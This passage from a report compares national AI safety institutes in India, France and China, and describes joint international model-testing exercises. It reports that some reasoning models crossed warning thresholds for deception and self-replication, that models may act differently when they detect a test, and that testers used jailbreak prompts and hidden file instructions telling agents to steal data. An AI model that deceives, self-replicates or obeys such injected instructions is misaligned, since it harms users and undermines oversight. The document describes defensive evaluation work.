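Working with Britain may be a quicker way for Canada to gain testing experience. On 13 October 2026 the two countries renewed their partnership on AI security, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) says combines "Canada's AI research strengths with the UK's expertise in AI testing and evaluation" (*Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance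 that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They are also "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, although Britain had announced in May 2024 that it planned secondments with Canada's future institute. A Canadian engineer who spent a year in London could learn to run the kind of test that Canada has not yet published, but ISED would need a technical post for that engineer afterwards.

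## India's central office with teams in partner institutions

Under India's plan, a central office could tell teams in universities, companies and public bodies across the country what to test. Canada's ministry can't do this with professors on CIFAR grants. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. Nearly two years later, there is no public sign that any of the planned teams has started work. The government has funded 13 research projects on responsible AI, but it invited proposals for all of them before it announced the institute.

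### How the hub would assign work

The central office in India's hub-and-spoke model belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme to expand the country's computing power, AI models and skills. According to the official announcement, IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the mission would "incubate" the institute while universities and companies joined as partners. IndiaAI, which runs the mission, is a division of the Digital India Corporation, which works under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY).

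Under the call for partners that IndiaAI opened on 9 May 2025, each partner sets up a dedicated cell to do whatever work the institute assigns. The institute can change that work as the technology changes. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists funding opportunities, the criteria for dividing up tasks include the partner's expertise, the areas it offered to cover, the make-up of its cell, and the institute's own work plan.

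With a work plan, India's hub could decide which test it needed and choose a cell to run it, instead of waiting for researchers to propose a test or for network members to volunteer.

Kumar's *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* reports that each cell must have a leader with more than ten years' experience in AI and at least three technical staff, one of them stationed at the ministry in New Delhi. Ten partners would bring in at least 30 technical staff. Ten of them would work in the ministry, where they could help the hub write instructions and check results. By comparison, Korea's institute had six people testing models in September 2026.

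The hub can allot work, but the funding and staffing terms limit its control. A partner has to pay at least half the cost of its project and can't spend IndiaAI's share on hardware. It also employs most of the cell's staff at its own site. A university paying that much will probably want work its researchers can publish, and it can leave if the hub keeps sending it routine tests.

The eligibility rules exclude subsidiaries of foreign companies. This stops the Indian arm of an American developer from testing its parent's models, but it also excludes some of the people in India most likely to have worked on frontier models. Indian companies that build AI can still apply, so the hub would have to make sure none of them tested its own products.

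### Thirteen projects and who chose them

The mission selected its first eight projects in October 2024, NDTV reported. Two months later the government listed them in an answer to parliament, MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), while it was still consulting on what the institute should do. A second call, opened on 10 December 2024, drew more than 400 proposals. Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) announced five winners in October 2025. According to the release, a committee of outside and government experts assessed the proposals. The release does not mention the institute.

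| Round | Who is building it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| First | IIT Jodhpur | Machine unlearning for generative models |
| First | IIT Roorkee | Synthetic data to reduce bias in datasets |
| First | National Institute of Technology Raipur | Ways to reduce bias in healthcare AI |
| First | Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, Mindgraph | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security |
| First | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Privacy-preserving machine learning |
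| First | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Tools to assess a model's fairness |
| First | Civic Data Labs | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms |
| First | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Centre | Track-LLM, a framework for assessing the risks of language models |
| Second | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras | Saakshya, a deepfake detector |
| Second | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh forensic service | AI Vishleshak, which detects audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures |
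| Second | IIT Kharagpur | Real-time detection of fake voices |
| Second | Digital Futures Lab, Karya | Tests for gender bias in farming models |
| Second | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad | Anvil, a security testing tool for generative AI |

(The IITs are India's leading public engineering universities, and the IIITs specialise in information technology.)

Machine unlearning removes information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It could help when a model has memorised someone's private data. Police and courts could use the deepfake detectors, which may explain why a state forensic service joined one of the projects.

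Anvil and Track-LLM are closest to the work of a testing institute. Judging by their titles, none of the 13 projects measures whether a frontier model could break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon. As in Canada, the first round of funding went mainly to work on harms that people already face.

All 13 are grants for work that researchers proposed, so India has so far built a funded programme. IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool* likewise invited proposals for a tool to stress-test AI systems, whereas a hub with working cells could have given the task to one of them. Official publicity has blurred the distinction. A government statement relayed by Lokmat Times, for instance, presented the mission's projects as part of the institute's work.

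### Has the institute opened?

Official descriptions of the institute's status conflict. The May 2025 call for partners said the institute "has been established", but Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* described the call that summer as a call to set up the institute. IndiaAI extended the call's deadline from 9 June to 9 July 2025. It does not seem to have since published a list of the chosen partners or the number of cells in operation.

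In March 2026 New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described the institute as already at work. But it listed only eight projects and said that others, including deepfake detectors, were still under evaluation. The government had announced the selection of those other projects five months earlier, so the magazine was probably reusing old text.

A government update in July also described the institute as established, according to SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary for students preparing for civil service exams. The summary is unreliable on at least one point, because it assigns the mission's entire budget to AI safety.

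The most informative statement came on 7 October 2026 from Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that 13 projects were in place and that the mission intended to add more "following the formal constitution" of the institute. This wording, which is the newspaper's paraphrase, more naturally suggests that the institute had not yet been formally constituted, though it could refer to a step the government had already taken. An opinion article published a week earlier, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), also treated India as lacking an institute.

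These accounts are consistent if "established" means only that the government had decided to create the institute and given it a place in the mission. The government has not officially confirmed that the hub has assigned a task to a partner, and it does not seem to have named a head for the institute or published a staff number. In 2025 the call for partners directed questions to a fellow at the ministry whose email address suggests that they worked on the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. The hub evidently had few staff of its own at that point.

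### A fifth of one per cent

The institute has no separate public budget, but the Safe & Trusted AI pillar of the mission, to which it belongs, does. MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), another answer to parliament, lists ₹20.46 crore (about $2.3 million) for the pillar over five years. That is 0.2% of the mission's ₹10,371.92 crore and a fifth of what the mission set aside for overheads and contingencies. The parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology repeated the figure in March 2026 in *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), so the government had apparently not raised it.

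The pillar's average of about ₹4 crore a year is roughly a twentieth of what the US centre receives. Indian salaries are lower, but the money also has to pay for the 13 projects. If a specialist costs ₹30 lakh (3 million rupees) a year, ten cells of three people would cost ₹9 crore. Even if the partners paid half, the remaining ₹4.5 crore would exceed the pillar's yearly average. Either the partners would have to pay much more than half, or the government would have to add money before the cells could open.

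Computing power should be much easier to find. The mission's computing budget is more than 220 times that of the safety pillar, and by February 2025 cloud companies had offered the mission 18,693 GPUs. A tiny share of these would exceed the Korean institute's five servers. The Indian institute would still need money to test closed models, which run on their developers' machines.

### Why India might want many teams

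Language is a strong reason to spread the work. Kim Myung-joo argued for testing in Korea because a model may be safe in English and unsafe in Korean, and the same reasoning applies to each of the 22 languages that India's constitution recognises. One laboratory would struggle to hire skilled, fluent testers for all of them. The expertise is already scattered, since 12 universities and technical institutes are taking part in the 13 projects.

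AI can also cause harms in India that foreign testers are unlikely to look for. A chatbot may give a farmer different advice about seeds or credit if it treats farmers as men by default, and the project by Digital Futures Lab and Karya is meant to detect such bias. During the 2024 consultation, Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024) asked for a map of the safety problems that arise when people use AI in Indian conditions. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* argued that the partners should include civil society groups and startups as well as universities, with the hub setting the agenda.

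Carnegie Endowment (2024) found experts and officials in India divided over an institute. Some thought it could act as a bridge between rich and developing countries, while others worried that it would become another regulatory bureaucracy. People involved in international negotiations told Carnegie that access to computing mattered at least as much to India as safety.

Grants could also pay universities to test models in Tamil or study bias in farming advice, but a hub can make their results comparable and decide who tests what. Deciding who tests what could help with a problem that Korea has at ETRI. Academics at six Indian institutions are building a family of Indian language models called BharatGen, with ₹235 crore of public money. Two of the six, IIT Madras and IIT Mandi, also hold safety projects. If they became partners, the hub could send BharatGen's models to a university that didn't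 help build them.

### What the hub would need

The hub needs people who know how to design tests so that results from different cells are comparable. If it asked ten cells to test whether a chatbot will help with a phone scam, each in a different language, and every cell wrote its own questions, a high failure rate in Tamil might only mean that the Tamil team wrote harder ones. The hub would have to decide how to adapt the questions to each language, how many attempts the model gets and what counts as a failure, then rescore a sample of each cell's answers. A small office of administrators could distribute the money but couldn't judge whether a cell had done the work well.

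Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the same October event that India had not produced any AI safety benchmarks of its own. Vatsa's university holds two of the 13 projects, so the criticism comes from an institution that the mission funds. The farming project should produce one benchmark on a narrow subject. A shared set of test questions in several Indian languages would be a sensible first project for the hub, because no single grant-holder has much reason to build it.

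The partners would also need common rules on data. Japan's institute found that differing information policies across five organisations slowed it down, and India's institute could involve many more organisations. A forensic service, for example, may hold voice recordings from criminal cases that it can't send to a university in another state. On 31 October 2026 the ministry launched a handbook on sharing data while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The handbook may give the partners a common starting point, but it deals with data for training AI. Test questions need stricter handling, because a test becomes useless if a developer trains a model on its questions.

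Steady funding matters more in this model than in a grant programme because a cell is meant to be a standing team that can take on one task after another. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 for five years. A cell that opened in January 2027 would have a little over two years left in that period, about the length of one of Canada's larger grants.

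## France's and China's networks of existing organisations

The members of a network institute keep their own staff, budgets and heads. Unlike India's central office, which is meant to assign work, the institute has to persuade its members to do it or rely on whatever power the government already has over each of them.

France and China both launched networks around the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. France's National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) joins four public bodies and works mainly on evaluation and regulation at home. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) joins universities, laboratories and state research bodies, and its first job was to represent China abroad. In both countries, some members tested AI systems before the network existed, so adding up the members' staff and tests would overstate what the network has contributed.

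### INESIA's four members and two supervisors

The French government launched INESIA on 31 January 2025 to bring together four national organisations "already in existence" (Campus France, *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*, 2025). One of them is LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory (LNE, 2025).

| Member | What it is | What it can offer |
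|---|---|---|
| ANSSI | The national cybersecurity agency | Knowledge of how attackers break into systems |
| Inria | The national institute for computing research | AI researchers, and links to universities |
| LNE | The national measurement and testing laboratory | More than 15 years of testing AI systems |
| PEReN | The government's centre of expertise on digital regulation | Technical help for regulators |

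Two government offices steer the network. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) serves the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE) is the part of the economy ministry that supports French business. They have more power over some members than others. ANSSI belongs to the SGDSN and PEReN sits in the economy ministry, so the government can give them orders. Inria and LNE are public establishments with their own directors and boards. Ministers can influence their funding and goals, but can't easily reassign one of their engineers for a month.

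INESIA has no legal personality, and the government created no new entity for it, as Fabien Le Voyer, the director of Inria's AI programme, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025). A body without legal personality can't employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name, so a member or another part of the state has to employ the people who do INESIA's work. Britain's institute is not a separate legal body either, but a single ministry employs its whole team and signs its agreements, whereas INESIA's four members each have their own management and priorities.

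Because of INESIA's legal form, any funds also have to pass through one of its members or a ministry. LNE says the state's investment plan, France 2030, supports the institute. Neither LNE nor Inria gave a budget or staff number for INESIA when they described its launch.

### A work programme tied to the EU's AI law

INESIA's three official missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of AI models, make advanced models secure, and support regulation. Le Voyer said it would support regulation by supplying metrics, methods and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, which cover matters such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency.

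Those articles apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, many of which are far less advanced than frontier models. The European Commission's AI Office, not France, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. INESIA could therefore do this part of its job well without testing a frontier model. Le Voyer described INESIA's wider scope as a major difference from the other institutes, which deal mostly with the security of advanced AI.

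In a government draft of September 2025, France's consumer protection authority and enterprise directorate proposed dividing enforcement of the AI Act among many existing regulators (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025). For example, the data protection authority would check biometric systems and hiring software, and the banking supervisor would check AI in financial services. ANSSI and PEReN would provide a shared pool of technical skills. This is sensible, because a dozen regulators don't each need a team of AI engineers. But these two INESIA members would be doing work close to what they already did, and the government could have set up the same pool without INESIA.

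On 22 September 2026 Inria announced a €13.5 million research programme called "Évaluation de l'IA" under France 2030, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a French research information service. This is probably the programme that Le Voyer had listed among INESIA's tasks, since Inria leads both and the subject is the same. LNE and Inria had signed an agreement on 23 May 2024 to set up an "AI Evaluation" programme, eight months before INESIA opened. The funding was announced 20 months after the opening.

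The programme is the clearest sign that French evaluation research is growing. Its funding, converted to the same currency, is somewhat smaller than the C$27 million that Canada first gave CIFAR. Like the Canadian funding, it may add more to research capacity than to state capacity.

### INESIA's first results

One early project was a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their test scores. Inria planned it with LNE, GENCI (the national supercomputing agency), Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and the government's AI coordination office. The plan included new tests in French, one based on questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam. This would help French companies choose a model, because developers report many of their scores on English tests. But the exam questions measure how well a model answers in French, so the scores can't be used to judge whether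 it could break into a computer network.

All four of INESIA's members evidently also worked on a study of the cyber risks to AI systems. Inria described its own contribution as made through INESIA. ANSSI, which led the work, presented what appears to be the same document on 7 February 2025, a week after INESIA's launch. It listed Inria, LNE and PEReN as separate co-signatories, alongside 19 foreign partners and two French bodies outside the network, the data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency. ANSSI still issues AI advice in its own name, including an undated notice giving its opinion on what recent advances in AI mathematics mean for cryptography.

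The leaderboard and the risk study are substantive work by capable organisations, but neither tests what an attacker could do with a frontier model.

### How far LNE's 1,500 evaluations carry over

In 15 years, LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems that process language, process images or control robots. That is about 100 a year, so most must have been far smaller than the British institute's test on Zero Energy, which took five months to prepare.

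A laboratory might test transcription software by recording speakers with different accents, paying people to write out exactly what they said, and keeping those transcripts from the developer. It then runs the software on the recordings and counts the wrong words. The task is fixed, there is a correct answer, and the software cannot try harder.

Much of this experience is useful for testing frontier models. LNE's staff know how to choose a representative sample, keep test questions secret, estimate the error in a score and protect a client's trade secrets. NIST's measurement scientists brought similar skills to the American centre. LNE is also used to telling paying customers that their products have failed.

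The hardest part of a frontier test comes before any of this, when testers draw up the risk model and decide which tools and how many tokens to allow. A laboratory that perfectly followed a procedure with a low token limit would get a precise, repeatable and badly misleading result. A frontier model, unlike transcription software, may also behave differently if it detects signs of a test. LNE's work on robots is probably the closest to frontier testing, since a robot acts in an environment and can fail in ways its tester did not expect.

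LNE and Inria seem to have recognised early that LNE's existing methods were not enough to evaluate general-purpose models. Their 2024 agreement called for research on security risks and for new methods to evaluate these models. They also planned a regular international campaign to certify how well the models perform on a range of tasks.

The 1,500 evaluations are therefore good evidence that France has a professional testing laboratory, but weak evidence that it can test frontier models. They also support the best argument for the network, which is that a team drawn from LNE, ANSSI and Inria would have most of the skills that a frontier cyber test requires. LNE has expertise in measurement, ANSSI knows how real attackers work, and Inria has people who understand how models learn.

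### CnAISDA's members and the notable absences

The newest public list of CnAISDA's founders is in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. It names eight founders, but the wording doesn't rule out others.

| Kind of organisation | Founding members |
|---|---|
| Universities | Tsinghua University, Peking University |
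| Laboratories and research institutes | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Bodies under the industry ministry | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) |

Tsinghua University is at the centre of the group. Singer, Elmgren and Guest noted in their 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, that the association's listed address and telephone number were both at Tsinghua. Three of its best-known supporters were also at the university: Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign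 affairs.

CCID is the unusual member of CnAISDA because it had done little work on AI. It coordinates more than 20 other bodies, including the national semiconductor association, and Singer and colleagues suggested that it might do the same administrative work for CnAISDA. They also suggested that it might represent industrial development interests in a group with many safety experts.

The most confusing absence from the association's member list is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, also known as Beijing-AISI, which works for the city of Beijing and appears to test Chinese models for safety. Its director, Zeng Yi, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September, he showed a slide at the United Nations with an English translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA now uses. Zeng is also a professor at the Institute of Automation, which is a member of the association.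 A foreign official looking for "the Chinese AI safety institute" could easily contact the wrong organisation.

No AI company is on the association's list either, although 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed safety commitments through an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. The association therefore lacks the organisations that build most of China's leading models. It also leaves out the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is one of the main authorities that write the country's AI rules and the regulator best placed to demand access to those models.

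China's government joined the main candidates for national institute into a network partly to avoid choosing between them. During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and some put up websites claiming the title. China also wanted a place in international talks. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted that other countries' institutes had formed their network without China, and interpreted the new association as an attempt to be included.

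### The Carnegie paper of June 2025

Singer, Elmgren and Guest based their account on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents. They concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in discussions with other countries, and that it did not seem built to test frontier models. They found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its website appeared to exist only in English, which fits a body created for foreign partners.

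Its official standing was also unclear. Fu wrote that the association had government support, and the researchers found this credible but could not establish which department supported it. They thought it could be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. The association's name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

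Singer and colleagues still saw some value in the arrangement, which had given foreign institutes a single point of contact and given Chinese scientists who worried about catastrophic risks a platform and better access to officials. They expected most of the effect to come through the influence of those scientists and their home institutions. In October 2025 they reached much the same judgement in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, writing that the body had brought together leading experts but faced obstacles in turning its ambitions into influence.

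The paper groups CnAISDA with the Canadian, French and Indian institutes because all four spread their work across existing organisations. But Canada's ministry has money to distribute, while CnAISDA, as far as the researchers could tell, had none.

### What the Chinese members test

Singer and colleagues named CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory as members that can test models without the association's help. Some of their tests check for answers that would damage China's image, which matters to the Chinese government but has little to do with frontier risks. Others resemble tests run abroad, such as checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues warned that the quality of this work was sometimes hard to judge. BAAI has also worked with Singapore on red teaming.

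The Shanghai laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) is one of the most detailed examples. It assesses recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each area it uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which a developer should stop.

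No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, and only some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most also crossed it for biology and chemistry.

The range of subjects is close to the British institute's, and the researchers set out thresholds and reported where they were unsure, which is a strength. But the laboratory set those thresholds itself, and it also trains its own models. The reassuring result on cyberattacks no longer holds, judging by the attack code that GLM-5.3 wrote in Japan's test of October 2026.

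The study is also a product of the Shanghai laboratory. Its staff could have done the same work if nobody had founded CnAISDA.

### What had changed by July 2026

On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed workshop on frontier AI evaluation and standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. The only account available to outsiders is a summary published by one of the co-hosts, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University.

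Yao presented the Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capability, and Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai laboratory described a "maturity model", a scale for grading how well developed safety capabilities are.

The association had therefore moved closer to technical work since its launch. It now promises to advance research on frontier evaluation and to promote safety standards, as well as talking to foreign institutes. But the speakers presented the work of their own institutions, and the summary mentions no test by a CnAISDA team. Three of the four speakers and three of the four co-hosts came from Tsinghua. The role of AI safety institutions was a topic for open discussion, which suggests that the participants had not settled what such a body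 should do.

A workshop can still be useful. If the Shanghai laboratory adopts a Tsinghua benchmark because of a talk in July, the two can compare results, and the laboratory doesn't have to build its own version. That would be a small contribution by the network, though later publications would be needed to show that it had happened.

### Who can assign staff, sign and publish

A network adds technical capacity only if its members can do something together that they couldn't do alone. Three powers would make the difference.

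| Power | INESIA | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Assign staff to a test | Each member; the government can direct ANSSI and PEReN most easily | Each member |
| Sign an agreement for access to a model | A member or a ministry | In practice, a member |
| Publish a finding that embarrasses a member | The member that made it, or the two supervising offices | The member that made it |

If a developer offered France four days of access to an unreleased model, the SGDSN could order ANSSI to provide people who know how to attack networks, although this would take them away from defending French ones. But it would have to ask LNE for a measurement specialist and Inria for researchers, and their managers would have to release them within days. These people would have done little testing as a team, so they would be learning to work together during the four days.

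The developer would also want to know who was responsible if the model leaked. One member could sign the agreement and bind the others, or a ministry could sign for the state and bind them all. Inria already had agreements with the other three members before INESIA opened, which should make this quicker. Japan's institute has similar agreements with its partner laboratories, but it also has a secretariat that can start a test with its own staff.

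In China the lack of an access agreement matters less for some models, because many leading developers publish their models' weights. Any member can download and test these models on the day of release. Access before release is harder, because a developer may not want to show its next model to BAAI or the Shanghai laboratory, which build models themselves, or to Tsinghua, where the developer Z.ai began. A neutral team could solve this problem, but the association has no team of its own. American developers are even less likely to share, since the US Commerce Department, which the American centre belongs to, has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations.

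A network might do better than a single institute at publishing its findings. One instruction stopped the American centre's public reports, but a member of a network can publish alarming findings without the other members' consent. How much protection this gives depends on the state. The French government supervises all four members of INESIA, and the Chinese government could easily silence all eight members of CnAISDA.

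Findings that embarrass a fellow member are harder to handle. Readers might suspect the Shanghai laboratory of rivalry if it reported that a Tsinghua team's model was dangerous, or of loyalty if it kept quiet. In France, LNE offers companies help in meeting the AI Act's requirements, while INESIA supports the regulators who enforce them. If PEReN found a serious fault in a system that LNE had passed, the decision on a joint report would go to the SGDSN and the DGE, and the DGE's job is to help French companies grow. There is no clear public example of either network publishing a result against a member's interests, so outsiders don't know whether they would.

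### The case for starting with existing organisations

Defenders of networks can reply that the skilled people already work in these organisations. A new French unit could not have acquired LNE's 15 years of experience, and recruiting from Inria and ANSSI would mostly have moved the same specialists from one public body to another. This argument is strong because Japan and Korea had difficulty finding evaluators. A network also costs little, and a government that decides it was a mistake does not have to close an agency.

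But these people were already busy. When an ANSSI engineer spends an hour on an INESIA test, ANSSI loses an hour of other work unless someone pays for a replacement. The network makes better use of existing staff only if their work for it is more valuable than the work they put aside, or if it brings money for new posts.

Networks have not been especially quick to start, either. In 2024, Institut Montaigne's *Pour une autorité française de l'IA* warned that France was falling behind Britain, the United States and Singapore. It proposed an evaluation centre made up of existing bodies, as a first step towards an authority with its own law. The government launched INESIA at the end of January 2025, about 15 months after Britain announced its institute, but did not create the authority. Japan took eight weeks to open an institute inside an agency. France may have timed its launch to suit an international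 summit it was about to host, so the delay is not strong evidence that networks are slow to organise. It does show that having trained people ready does not guarantee an early start.

To limit duplication, a network needs someone who can tell a member to stop. If two laboratories are building the same cyber test, neither has much reason to stop, and a network without money can offer them nothing in exchange. France is better placed than China because Inria can use the new research programme to pay for missing tests and turn down copies of existing ones. Some duplication is still useful. For example, other evaluators' scores for GLM-5.3 supported the Japanese institute's corrected score. CnAISDA could do something similar with few resources by asking three of its members to test one open-weight model separately, then publishing their scores together and explaining any differences.

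France could go further by giving INESIA a small standing team. Each of its four members would lend two or three evaluators for a year at a time. One member would sign agreements with developers on behalf of all four, and they would agree on publication rules before the first test. INESIA would not need legal personality for this, but its members would have to give up some control over their own staff.

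## Tests the institutes have run together

Test results from different institutes are hard to compare because each institute picks its own models, tasks and settings. The International Network's joint exercises come closest to a common standard, because several institutes worked on the same models and tasks. The reports on these exercises record who did which part of the work. The network published three, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded every member's role in all three and had found no later exercise by October 2026. Singapore and Korea have since run a harder test between themselves.

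The network's ten members in July 2026 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator (Digital Watch, *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*). Two months earlier, Kim Myung-joo, the head of Korea's institute, had said that cooperation remained strong despite changes in American policy (Yoo, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, 2025). But the American institute, which had helped lead the first exercise, only commented on part of the second and did not take part in the third.

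### November 2024: one model, three scores

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public sets of questions. The first contained school maths problems, and the second tested reading comprehension, including questions that the text did not answer. The third, which only the American team ran, covered 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Two of the sets were probably too easy for the model, but the institutes mainly wanted to know whether they would get the same scores.

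The teams' scores on the maths problems differed at first. Singapore's team measured 89.9%, the British team 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. The engineers then shared their code and read one another's logs. They traced the gap to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning (International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*). Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

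On reading comprehension, the model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the British team's test and 82.7 in the American team's. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving their instructions. Both scores are valid, since a tester may want to know how a model does with basic instructions or how well it can do with help. But a gap of nine points between two institutes' published results may reflect only how they ran the test.

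### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore and Japan led most of the second exercise, which tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, which first appeared in June 2025. The exercise used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules).

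The participants translated these prompts into nine other languages, though not every prompt into every language, and produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. Singapore's staff then ran the prompts through both models, and a third model classified each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Finally, people at each participating institute judged the answers in the languages they knew, following a guide that Singapore had written. Where the human and model judgments differed, the human judgment counted.

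People accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model got which score. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area.

The judging model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one example, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The tested model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test would need, and only the human reviewer objected.

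Canada's reviewers found that machine translation kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, and that some prompts did not fit Canadian law, such as one that treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as still in copyright. Most languages had few reviewers, and the reported results came from a single run.

Britain led a separate strand on hacking. Its staff gave Mistral Large the 40 tasks of Cybench, a public benchmark, ten times in each of two languages, for a total of 800 attempts. They also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. The institutes agreed on settings and software beforehand, which saved much of the debugging the pilot had needed, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

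### July 2025: AI agents

In the third exercise, Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of private information. Agents were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the user made a harmless request but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data. A third kind needed care, such as posting a batch of tweets when one included a password. The tools were simulated, so no agent could send real money or messages.

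*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed an average of 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. These rates reflect both safety and competence, so they are less alarming than they look next to the earlier exercise. An agent failed if it helped a fraudster, but also if it could not work out how to use a tool for a harmless task. In the English tests, roughly 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures.

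This time the participants had to translate 132 tools into each language as well as the tasks. The tools were pieces of code, so if a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent could fail because the names didn't match. Some of the simulated tools were also unrealistic. A mock GitHub search did not accept commands that work on the real site, and a few agents remarked that they were in a simulation. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judging models disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of the results and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

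In the hacking strand, British, Australian and EU staff ran two open-weight models on Cybench and on 79 mostly easier tasks from another benchmark, Intercode. They used a version of Cybench that the US centre had written, though the centre did not take part in the testing.

The testers changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, while more randomness in the output lowered one model's score. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million also barely raised the score, but the British institute later found that stronger models could do much longer hacking tasks with 50 million tokens.

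### Singapore and Korea test the same agents twice

For their own test, Singapore and Korea agreed on a set of office and customer service tasks, but each built its own environment for them. One task was to prepare handover notes for new employees from files that also held private details about the people they were replacing. The institutes wanted to know whether agents leak data during ordinary work, so no attacker was involved.

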